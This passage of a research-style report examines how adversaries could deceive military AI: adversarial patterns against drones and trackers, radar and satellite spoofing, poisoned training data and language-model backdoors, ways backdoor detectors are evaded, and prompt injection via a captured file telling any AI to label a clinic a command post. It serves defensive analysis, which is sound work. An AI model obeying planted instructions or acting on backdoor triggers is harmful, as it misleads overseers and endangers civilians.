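where $z$ is the layout of the squares, $K$ the number of detectors and $L_k$ the score from detector $k$. (They also added a small term to keep the squares apart.) A layout that fools several different detectors is less likely to depend on the quirks of one.

Attacks have also transferred to products whose software the attackers had never seen. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested patterned umbrellas on drones that follow a person at a set distance. Such a drone judges distance by the size of the box its software draws around the person. The umbrella makes the box shrink, so the drone flies closer to compensate. The attack shows that a pattern can control a drone's movement as well as the labels its software assigns, though it neither hides a target nor creates one.

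The researchers designed their umbrellas using public tracking models. The pattern that transferred best between those models succeeded only 18.2% of the time on average, but it worked in most of its ten flights against each of three commercial drones. In six flights, it drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres to within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net gun. It brought a DJI Neo within crashing distance in six flights and a HoverAir in eight. The other umbrellas they tried on these drones failed, so an adversary would probably need to test several patterns on a real example of the weapon.

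An attacker who knows the model may still fail to fool it if the deployer has protected it. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial car detection, therefore distinguishes attackers who don't know about the defence from those who design their patch to defeat it.

### Creating a false target

There is much less evidence that an adversary can make a weapon fire at the wrong thing. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found that when trying to make software mistake one traffic sign for another specific sign, the hardest case was making it read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, probably because the two look so different. By the same logic, it should be easier to make software mistake an umbrella for a rifle than a loaf of bread for one.

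Making a classifier output a chosen label can be almost trivial in software. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) added a fog-like pattern to aerial images and produced the chosen label 99.93% of the time on one dataset. But the classifier was tested on digital images, and a real adversary would have to get into the system to alter the picture or somehow arrange real fog in the right shape.

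In the clearest recent example of a false target, words added to a civilian car led a drone tracker to pick it as a police car. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied a tracker that takes a written description of what to find. A detector picks out the cars, and a model that handles both images and text decides which one fits. The researchers asked for a Santa Cruz police patrol car and digitally placed the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the tracker picked the civilian car in 92% of images, compared with none when the words were absent. The figure was 91% on images not used to design the attack. With the open model InternVL, the tracker picked the civilian car in 66.5% of images, compared with 15% without the words.

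This attack required only the ability to test inputs on each model and some knowledge of its instructions, with no access to its internals. The choice of words mattered far more than their appearance. A well-chosen phrase in plain lettering still fooled GPT-4o 87% of the time, while a poorly chosen one never did, even in optimised colours.

The police-car test used edited images, though. The researchers tried printed signs only on a small robot car, which they made drive on when it should have stopped. A weapon that searched for targets from a written description could have the same weakness. People can also read the signs, so they can notice one more easily than a pattern that means nothing to them.

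An adversary can create false objects more directly on radar, by transmitting the echo itself. A radar measures distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so a transmitter that sends back a suitably delayed copy makes an object appear where there is none. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) surveys attacks on car radars that add false objects, remove real ones or shift them, including one system that works without prior knowledge of the radar's settings. *Photonic chip-based Reconfigurable Radar Compound Jamming Signal Generator* (2025) produced clusters of false targets in simulated radar images and moved the apparent centre of a real object.

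These attacks deceive the sensor, so they would work whether a trained model or a person examined the result. A false echo in an empty field could only cause the weapon to waste ammunition. To trigger an incident, the adversary would have to make the echo coincide with real people or vehicles and resemble something the weapon attacks. None of these experiments did that, and none used a physical object to make a military recogniser mistake a civilian for a combatant.

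### False positions, identities and messages

An adversary may not need to fool the recogniser at all if it can corrupt what the weapon receives from elsewhere.

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the travel times of signals from several satellites. For satellite $i$ it measures

$$\rho_i = \|p - s_i\| + c\,b,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the apparent distance to the satellite, $s_i$ the satellite's known position, $p$ the receiver's own position, $c$ the speed of light and $b$ the error of the receiver's clock. Position has three coordinates, so with the clock error there are four unknowns, and four satellites are enough to solve for them. Spoofing means transmitting imitation signals with slightly wrong timing. An error of one microsecond in a signal changes the apparent distance by 300 metres, and a consistent set of errors yields a plausible but false position. Open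 civilian signals are the easiest to imitate because their format is public. Military signals are encrypted, but an adversary may still be able to record and rebroadcast them with a delay.

If spoofing shifts a weapon's calculated position, the weapon misses its target by the same distance in the opposite direction. A drone whose receiver places it 300 metres too far east will strike 300 metres west of its target. The adversary can choose the shift, but to choose the victims it also needs to know roughly where the weapon is going.

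Spoofing could do more harm when the target is an autonomous weapon that searches a permitted area. If the false position shifts that area over the deployer's own trenches, the weapon may correctly recognise armed soldiers and attack them. Drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, as the one at Zaporizhzhia reportedly did, would not respond to false satellite signals. Receivers that do rely on satellites can look for contradictions with other sources. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, cites methods that check satellite positions against mobile-phone networks or Iridium communications satellites.

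An adversary can also interfere with identification signals. In the military system known as identification friend or foe, a radio interrogator sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back the right answer. Encryption makes the answer hard to forge, but an adversary might relay the challenge to a genuine friendly transponder and pass on its reply, making an enemy aircraft appear friendly. To cause friendly fire, the adversary must instead stop a real friend's answer from getting through, for example by jamming it. A missing answer does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, so whether the weapon fires depends on the deployer's rules. The adversary's task is much easier if those rules treat every silent aircraft as hostile.

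Civilian aircraft and ships generally broadcast their identity and position without encryption, which makes those messages easier to fake. For instance, a military aircraft could pose as an airliner. This also hides a target, but it may make the deployer less willing to trust broadcasts from real airliners afterwards.

In a swarm, drones share what they detect, and one drone may act on something that only another has seen. Shaza Arif, writing in the Australian defence publication The Forge in 2025, names communication links among the possible points of attack and warns that tampered data can undermine systems that combine several sources. The damage depends on how the swarm combines its reports. Suppose that it adds up evidence as

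$$\ell = \ell_0 + \sum_i r_i, \qquad P(\text{target}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}},$$

where $\ell_0$ is the starting assumption and $r_i$ is drone $i$'s report, positive if the evidence suggests a target and negative if it does not. Let $\ell_0$ be zero, and let five honest drones each report $-1$ for a bus. The swarm then puts the chance that the bus is a target below 1%. One false message with a value of $+8$ raises the total to 3 and the calculated chance to 95%. Putting a cap on each drone's report would prevent this, but the swarm would then respond less to a single drone that really had a clear view.

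To insert such a message, the adversary needs an unprotected link, a stolen key or a captured drone whose messages the others still accept. The message can name any place or vehicle within the swarm's reach and, unlike a printed pattern, doesn't require anyone to put anything there. The attack fails if the drone that fires must first recognise the target with its own camera, unless the adversary can fool that camera too.

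## How can a weapon be corrupted before it is fielded?

An adversary can poison a weapon by corrupting its data or model while developers are still building it. Kwik compares this to insurgents secretly adding an instruction to a squad's training programme, telling soldiers to rush to the centre of any red-carpeted room. The commander does not notice, because no earlier mission has involved a red carpet. When the squad later breaks into a building and reaches a red-carpeted foyer, the soldiers run to the middle without looking around, and bodyguards standing in plain sight shoot them. Real soldiers would have asked about such an odd instruction, but a training program adjusts a model to fit whatever examples it receives.

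### How a trigger gets into a model

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a model that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a bright mark to the bottom right corner of each copy and changed its label to the next digit, so that a marked 3 carried the label 4. Then they trained the model on both the originals and the copies. It misread 0.48% of unmarked digits, compared with 0.50% for a model trained on clean data. When the mark was present, it gave the wrong answer the researchers wanted more than 99% of the time.

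They did the same with a detector for American street signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misread 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean detector. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

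Training on the mixed examples amounts to solving

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{i \in C} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j \in P} L(f_\theta(\tau(x_j)), y_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $C$ for the clean examples and $P$ for the poisoned ones. $\tau(x_j)$ is an image with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the label the adversary wants. The two sums barely compete, because the trigger appears in none of the clean images, so the model can learn to respond to it without getting much worse at anything else. In one of the street-sign models, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons (the model's small calculating units) that became active only when the trigger was present.

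Developers normally test a model on images they kept out of the training data. If none of those images contains the trigger, the test measures only how the model performs on ordinary images. Testing on ten times as many ordinary images would measure that performance more precisely but still wouldn't show how the model responds to the trigger.

Someone who looked through the poisoned sign images could notice stop signs with the wrong label. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls poisoning with wrong labels a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct and the adversary subtly changes the images instead. This is harder, but it doesn't require control over the labels.

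*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) reports that early backdoors in object detectors worked on digital images but performed poorly in physical conditions. Later ones did better. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Al-Sarawi, Surya and Abbott (2022) used everyday objects as triggers to hide things from four kinds of detector in 19 real videos, and changes in distance, angle and lighting made little difference. *DETOUR* (2026) used an ordinary mug as a trigger. A backdoor trigger can therefore look completely normal, whereas an adversary facing a model without a backdoor has to search for a pattern that happens to fool it.

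### The supply chain of a military model

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) say in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that public datasets and pre-trained models are now entering military use because development without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Each outside dataset or model gives an adversary another opportunity to tamper with a weapon before it is fielded.

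| Step | Access the adversary needs | What it could corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | A way to place altered images where developers gather them | Images, but usually not their labels |
| Outside labelling | A job as a labeller, or a labeller's account | The labels that person handles |
| Public datasets | Control of a website that hosts part of the collection | Images for everyone who downloads them |
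| Pre-trained models | A model that developers choose to download, or access to the platform hosting it | The whole model, before developers adapt it |
| Software updates | Access to the developer's systems, or to the key that authenticates updates | The finished model |
| Battlefield data | A presence in front of the deployer's cameras | What the next version learns from |

Some of this access is cheap. Large public image collections are often lists of pictures stored on many different websites, and when a site's registration expires, anyone can buy the address and replace the pictures. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers called TrojAI, describes this method. It also describes how security researchers got into AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face and reached customers'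 private models. Labelling can be just as exposed. According to Kwik, the Pentagon has used gig-economy workers to label data for drones.

An insider can corrupt a model without breaking into the developer's systems. Reese and colleagues mention a report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged the training of a model. Updates give insiders another opportunity, because an update can replace a model that the deployer has tested with one that it hasn't. A digital signature proves that the update came from the developer, but a developer who doesn't know that a model is poisoned will still sign it.

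When a deployer trains a model on battlefield footage, the adversary decides what its own vehicles look like in that footage. Models readily learn irrelevant associations from such data. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grassy backgrounds. They call such accidental weaknesses "natural Trojans" because an attacker may be able to exploit them like planted ones. However, the deployer's own people still choose and label the footage, so the adversary can influence the training data but has little control over it.

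### How much poison it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, that a bigger training dataset doesn't dilute the effect of poisoned documents on a language model. Researchers used to express the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which implied that it would. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to give each a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

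Anthropic, whose researchers took part, notes that these backdoors were simple and their effects low-stakes. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, but a more harmful one has since survived such training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train language models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger was ordinary-looking text, their largest model issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on about 92% of test requests, compared with about 10% for a rare string of characters. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and tests of their ability on clean inputs did not reveal a problem.

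Success rose with model size in that study, but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that later training removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the largest kept under 15%. The two results may be compatible, because the propaganda study planted a general preference that shows up in ordinary use, where later training can correct it. Training on clean data is less likely to remove a response to a trigger, because the trigger doesn't appear in that data.

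The evidence for image models is thinner. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor under certain conditions, but only in models much simpler than a modern detector. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) tested a model that handles both images and text, and found that image triggers that worked poorly when 1% of the data was poisoned became reliable at about 5%.

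The attacker had less success in the most relevant military test. Liezenga and colleagues trained two detectors on pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a coloured patch to some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". The results varied with patch size.

| Training images poisoned | Patched test images that produced the false "military truck" label |
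|---|---|
| 20% (one detector only) | 5–10% |
| 30% | 17–39% |
| 40% | 35–52% |

In the most successful case, the detector's F1 score on clean images, which accounts for both missed and false detections, fell from 94.2% to 71.5%, a drop that a developer would almost certainly notice. The detectors also mistook many unpatched vehicles for military trucks, often about as frequently as patched ones, so the patch may not have caused all of the apparent successes.

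These percentages are far higher than the 0.00016% for language models, but the military collection held only 1,456 images, so even 40% is fewer than 600. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for detectors too, an attacker might be able to poison a far larger dataset with no more images, and they would be much harder to notice there. The experiment can't settle this, because large public collections of military images are scarce.

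### Finding a hidden trigger

The TrojAI teams settled on two ways to examine a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the model's weights. It is fast but works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that would activate a backdoor. For example, if one small patch makes the model label almost any image a speed limit sign, an examiner has reason to suspect a backdoor. Trigger inversion did better in the programme's tests, especially on larger models, but it requires far more computing. Natural Trojans cause false alarms with both methods, and a detector built for one kind of model often fails on another. Even when examiners find a trigger, they cannot yet be certain of removing the backdoor completely without damaging the model.

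A language model's output can sometimes reveal the trigger for its backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training data, which may include the poisoned examples, and then works out likely triggers. The company reports few false alarms on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has not been tried on models that also handle images. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model with a backdoor that made it write obsessively about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 freely generated passages had anything to do with the backdoor.

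A deployer that buys a closed model can't inspect its files. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) looked for triggers in six models using only their outputs. The better of its two methods found a trigger in 2.16% of test rounds, and on one of the models neither method found any.

Detection is harder still when the attacker knows the detection method. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors it examined. It succeeded in none of 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it, and evading detection did not make the backdoors less effective. A state that poisons a military model can read the same research, so the second result is the better guide for deployers.

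Checking the training images may be easier than checking the model. On their military images, Liezenga and colleagues' tool gave a patched image a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 94% of the time. However, it looks for visible patches and would probably miss an everyday object such as a mug. In March 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA was still looking for ways to examine military systems already in service, and its officials warned that none existed, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025).

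### Weapons that keep learning

An adversary can poison a weapon that keeps learning after fielding without ever reaching its developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a sentry system keeps a running average of what normal traffic looks like and updates it with each vehicle:

$$m_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,m_t + \eta\,x_t.$$

Here $m_t$ is the current average, $x_t$ the latest observation and $\eta$ the weight given to it. If $\eta$ is 0.01, a single odd vehicle barely changes the average. After 100 similar ones, the average has moved $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, of the way towards the adversary's chosen value. Spammers have tried the same gradual approach on Gmail's filter, according to Reese and colleagues.

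A smaller learning rate $\eta$ slows the adversary, but it also slows the adaptation that was the reason for letting the weapon learn. In the field there may also be nobody to label the weapon's sensor data correctly, so it may have to train on its own classifications. Its mistakes then become training data and lead to more mistakes. If the weapons share what they learn, the mistakes spread from one to another.

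A Homeland Security News Wire article points out that certification covers a system under particular conditions at a particular time, so it means less once the system has changed. The danger still lies mostly in the future. The same article says that neither the reported Ukrainian "Terminator" attack nor the Zaporizhzhia strike involved a weapon adapting to battlefield data. A frozen model isn't exposed to manipulation through such data until its next update. An adversary trying to teach a weapon the wrong thing would also have to guess what it learns from, usually without seeing the result.

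### One flaw in a whole fleet

Kwik warns that a backdoor could give an adversary brief control of a whole fleet. Some invented numbers show how much a shared model matters. Suppose that 1,000 drones each carry out one engagement, with a 0.1% chance of error that is independent of the others. The expected number of errors is

$$1{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1,$$

and the chance of ten or more is roughly one in ten million. Now suppose that all 1,000 run the same poisoned model, that all of them encounter the trigger, and that it works on 60%. Then

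$$1{,}000 \times 0.60 = 600$$

drones fail together. The other 400 have the same flaw, and escape only because of something like a bad angle or poor light.

An average error rate can hide this. If the trigger appeared on one mission in 600 and the drones made no other mistakes, they would average one error per mission, the same as in the independent case.

The figure of 600 depends on the adversary getting the trigger in front of every drone before anyone reacts. If only 20 drones pass the place where it is displayed, the expected number of failures is 12. Operators who still have a radio link might recall the rest after the first few errors. Buying drones from several manufacturers would help only if the manufacturers had not all started from the same public model.

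### Closed data and poor aim

The main objection to this threat is that armies keep their data secret and poisoning is hard to target. An adversary may not know what labels the finished system will use or how it will act on them. Liezenga and colleagues found no clear rule for choosing the size of the patch, and doubt that a real adversary could carry out the necessary trial and error unnoticed. Poison in a public model could also end up in the adversary's own weapons. Reese and colleagues report that scans of models in public repositories have found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

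Secrecy protects the later stages of development better than the earlier ones. An army that trains on secret images may still have started from a public model, and a backdoor in that model can survive the retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained their poisoned American sign detector on clean Swedish signs. It recognised 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, slightly more than a detector that started from an unpoisoned model, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

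The retrained detector made more mistakes when the trigger was present, but the attacker could no longer choose which mistakes. That would suit an adversary who wants the deployer to lose confidence in a weapon. An adversary who wants the weapon to fire on the deployer's own tanks would probably need access to the army's secret images and labels, which usually requires an insider. For a drone's target recogniser, then, the steps that are easiest to reach tend to give the attacker the least control over which mistakes it makes.

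The objection is weaker for language models. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker got the agents to issue one particular command without knowing anything about the later training. An army that adapts a public language model to help its officers choose targets can't assume that keeping its own data secret would prevent a similar attack.

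## How can manipulated data mislead the people who choose targets?

An adversary who can't corrupt a weapon's model may still be able to mislead the officers who decide what it should hit. Many armed forces now use decision-support systems to help choose targets. If false data leads an officer to approve the wrong building, even a missile with no AI of its own can work perfectly and still kill the wrong people.

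The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 project to find objects in drone video. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

### From a camera to a strike order

Suppose a drone films a truck. A computer-vision model labels it a possible target, and a yellow box appears around it on a Maven user's screen. The software puts the truck on a map alongside satellite images, radar returns, intercepted signals and documents that may concern the same place, a step engineers call data fusion. The user checks the label and selects the truck as a target. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack it, using distance, fuel and time to strike, and the user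 can order the strike from the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes these steps and reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its version of Maven from 179 data sources in 2024.

Strikes planned in advance involve more people. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) lists six steps. A commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders. Maven speeds up at least some of this work, though Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

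Maven has also included Anthropic's large language model Claude since late 2024, but accounts of Claude's role conflict. Defense One describes it as an interface that helps other modules work together and does not recommend targets directly. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank targets in Iran.

### Where false data could get in

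| Step | What happens | What an adversary could try |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sensors, informants and public sources supply reports | Fake signals, forged documents, false social-media posts |
| Labelling | Models mark possible targets in images | Adversarial inputs, or poisoning of the model |
| Fusion | Software links reports about one place | Planting the same false story in several feeds |
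| Recommendation | Software ranks targets, and a language model may summarise documents | Hidden instructions in a document |
| Human review | Analysts, lawyers and commanders check the proposal | Nothing more, if they see only the false data |
| Strike and assessment | Damage reports help to generate the next list of targets | False reports that a target survived, or that it didn't |

These are possibilities, and nobody has publicly reported any of them working against Maven. Public sources are the easiest to reach. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* says that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armies to mix secret intelligence with commercial and open-source information. Each added source makes the system more useful but also more exposed to manipulation. Some open data is already unreliable. Irregular Warfare Initiative's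 *Under the Radar* describes how criminals fake ships' identity and position broadcasts to hide illegal activity, and how Russia, China and Iran have begun to do the same.

Fusion should protect against a single false report, because the other sources will contradict it. It can do the opposite if the software counts copies of one report as separate evidence. Suppose that one warehouse in 100 in some district stores missiles, and that a certain kind of report is ten times as likely to appear about a missile store as about an ordinary warehouse. After $n$ independent reports, the odds are

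$$\frac{P(\text{store})}{P(\text{ordinary})} = \frac{1}{99} \times 10^{n}.$$

One report raises the probability from 1% to about 9%, and three independent reports raise it to about 91%. But if an adversary wrote the first report and the other two repeat it, the correct figure is still at most 9%. An analyst who sees three matching entries on a map may have no easy way to tell that they share an origin.

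Language models can also be misled by instructions hidden in the documents they read, which security researchers call prompt injection. A model receives the user's question and the documents as one run of text, and can't always distinguish instructions from other text. An adversary could let the military using the model capture a file containing an instruction for any AI system to describe a certain clinic as a command post. According to CSIS, one of Maven's tools lets users run analyses on documents they upload, so outside text can reach the model. An analyst might notice the instruction when reading the whole file, but not when reading only the model's summary. The developers may have filters against this, and the adversary would have to guess which files will be captured and what questions an analyst will ask about them.

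### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said the effort was nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, which is consistent with a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

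Staff had prepared the target list before the strikes began, so the average of one strike every 86 seconds, or a thousand in a day, doesn't show how long anyone had to think about each target. But drawing up lists of proposed targets used to take hours, and Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes, according to officials involved in a Pentagon investigation cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

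Little public evidence shows how accurate Maven is at this speed. In evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These 2024 figures are the most recent available, according to War on the Rocks. Maven has probably improved a good deal since then, but the comparison measured only mistakes that nobody was trying to cause.

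### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the Iran war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report and found that an AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN first reported the episode on September 18, citing four people familiar with it (summarised in Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). One of the four said the report "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying.

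The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. It also says it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. No account links it to Maven.

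Officials caught the chatbot's mistake by checking the underlying intelligence, which stopped the boarding. Nobody has suggested that China or Iran planted the error, but an adversary could aim for the same result by forging the manifest. The same check would then be less likely to catch the error, because the forged intelligence might seem to confirm the chatbot's report.

### The school at Minab

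The strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, shows what can happen when targeting data is wrong. On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, which stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. According to the Los Angeles Times, US officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation said that the target database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

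Evidence that the school was separate from the base had existed for years. Commercial satellite images show walls and separate entrances dividing the two by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings on the ground in 2018. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff later loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

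The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that intelligence personnel, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and that confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout. The Pentagon had teams that looked for civilians near proposed targets, but it had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and no member reviewed the school. Such a review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

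How much AI contributed is also unclear. The officials told the *Los Angeles Times* that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. In March, other officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Klare. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so outsiders don't know what Maven displayed about the site or how Maven came to recommend the school. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, which suggests the system did not do this adequately before.

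The death toll differs by source. In early March, Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, reported the figure given by Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported a range from Iranian officials. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reported two later counts, and members of the US Congress used another figure in an October letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026).

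| Origin of the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador in Geneva | 150 students | not given separately |
| Iranian officials, March | 168 to 180 | "mostly" girls aged 7 to 12 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| Los Angeles Times | more than 150 | at least 123 |
| Letter from members of Congress | 175 | 120 |

The prosecutor's own list of victims adds up to 155. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any number. The later counts give very similar numbers of children who died and differ mainly in the number of adults.

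There is no evidence that anyone manipulated the Minab data; the record was old. But if an adversary had planted a false entry in the same database, it would have reached the same reviewers, and they would have had the same reasons to believe it. Planting one would be hard because the database is classified. Feeding false reports to the people who maintain it is an older and easier method.

### Why people accept a wrong answer

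Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and to overlook or discount evidence against them. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence may have made the second mistake.

People who use an automated aid can miss events it doesn't report and follow its advice when it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had only their instruments. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it missed it about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65%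 of the time, even though their instruments were accurate and contradicted it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiments closest to a strike decision, published in 2024 as *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They showed people a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then showed one again without its mark. Participants had to identify it as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot commented on each answer. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, but its advice was actually random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67% in the second, which had 423. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

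It was reasonable for participants in that experiment to change their minds, because they had only a brief memory to go on and had reason to think the robot had useful information. An officer given a manipulated recommendation may be in the same position, with weak evidence of their own and a system that has usually been right.

Manipulated data can do more harm when the system has a good record. In a 2007 study of a simulated command task, Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people match enemy targets with friendly units, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When the aid recommended a decision, its mistakes reduced people's accuracy more at 80% reliability than at 60%. They also reduced accuracy more than the mistakes of an aid that only organised the information and left the choice to the person. An adversary who saves a manipulation for one important moment therefore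 benefits from the system's earlier correct answers.

Most of these participants were students or members of the public, and no one's life depended on their answers. Trained officers may do better. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 study by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, offers some support for this. In the study, 9,000 adults from nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, people who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI.

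### Is a human approver enough?

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue for keeping a person in the decision in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*. Researchers have made image classifiers label a slightly altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich, a mistake no human operator looking at it would make. Because people and models fail in different ways, a person can act as a "fail-safe" when someone deceives the model. The argument is strong for a sentry gun whose operator sees the camera picture and has time to look at it.

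Human review is a weaker safeguard when the operator sees only the model's output. Amoroso and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can also attack decision-support systems, and even the explanations those systems give. They cite an experiment in which researchers made tiny changes to a picture of a truck on a road. The classifier still labelled it a truck, but its explanation module attributed the answer entirely to the cloudy sky. An officer who relied on such explanations could reject a correct target, or approve a false one if an adversary made a wrong label look well founded.

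Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, argues more broadly that a commander may keep full legal authority and still make the decision after algorithms have determined which information the commander sees and which options look feasible.

Adding more approvers helps only if they look at different evidence. Let $q$ be the chance that one reviewer misses a false target. If $k$ reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is

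$$P(\text{all miss}) = q^{k}.$$

With $q = 0.5$ and five independent reviewers, the chance that all five miss the error is about 3%. If they all trust the same database entry, each additional reviewer adds almost nothing, and the chance stays close to 50%. At Minab, the lawyer, the imagery specialist and the commander may all have done their jobs properly while assuming that the database entry for the site was correct.

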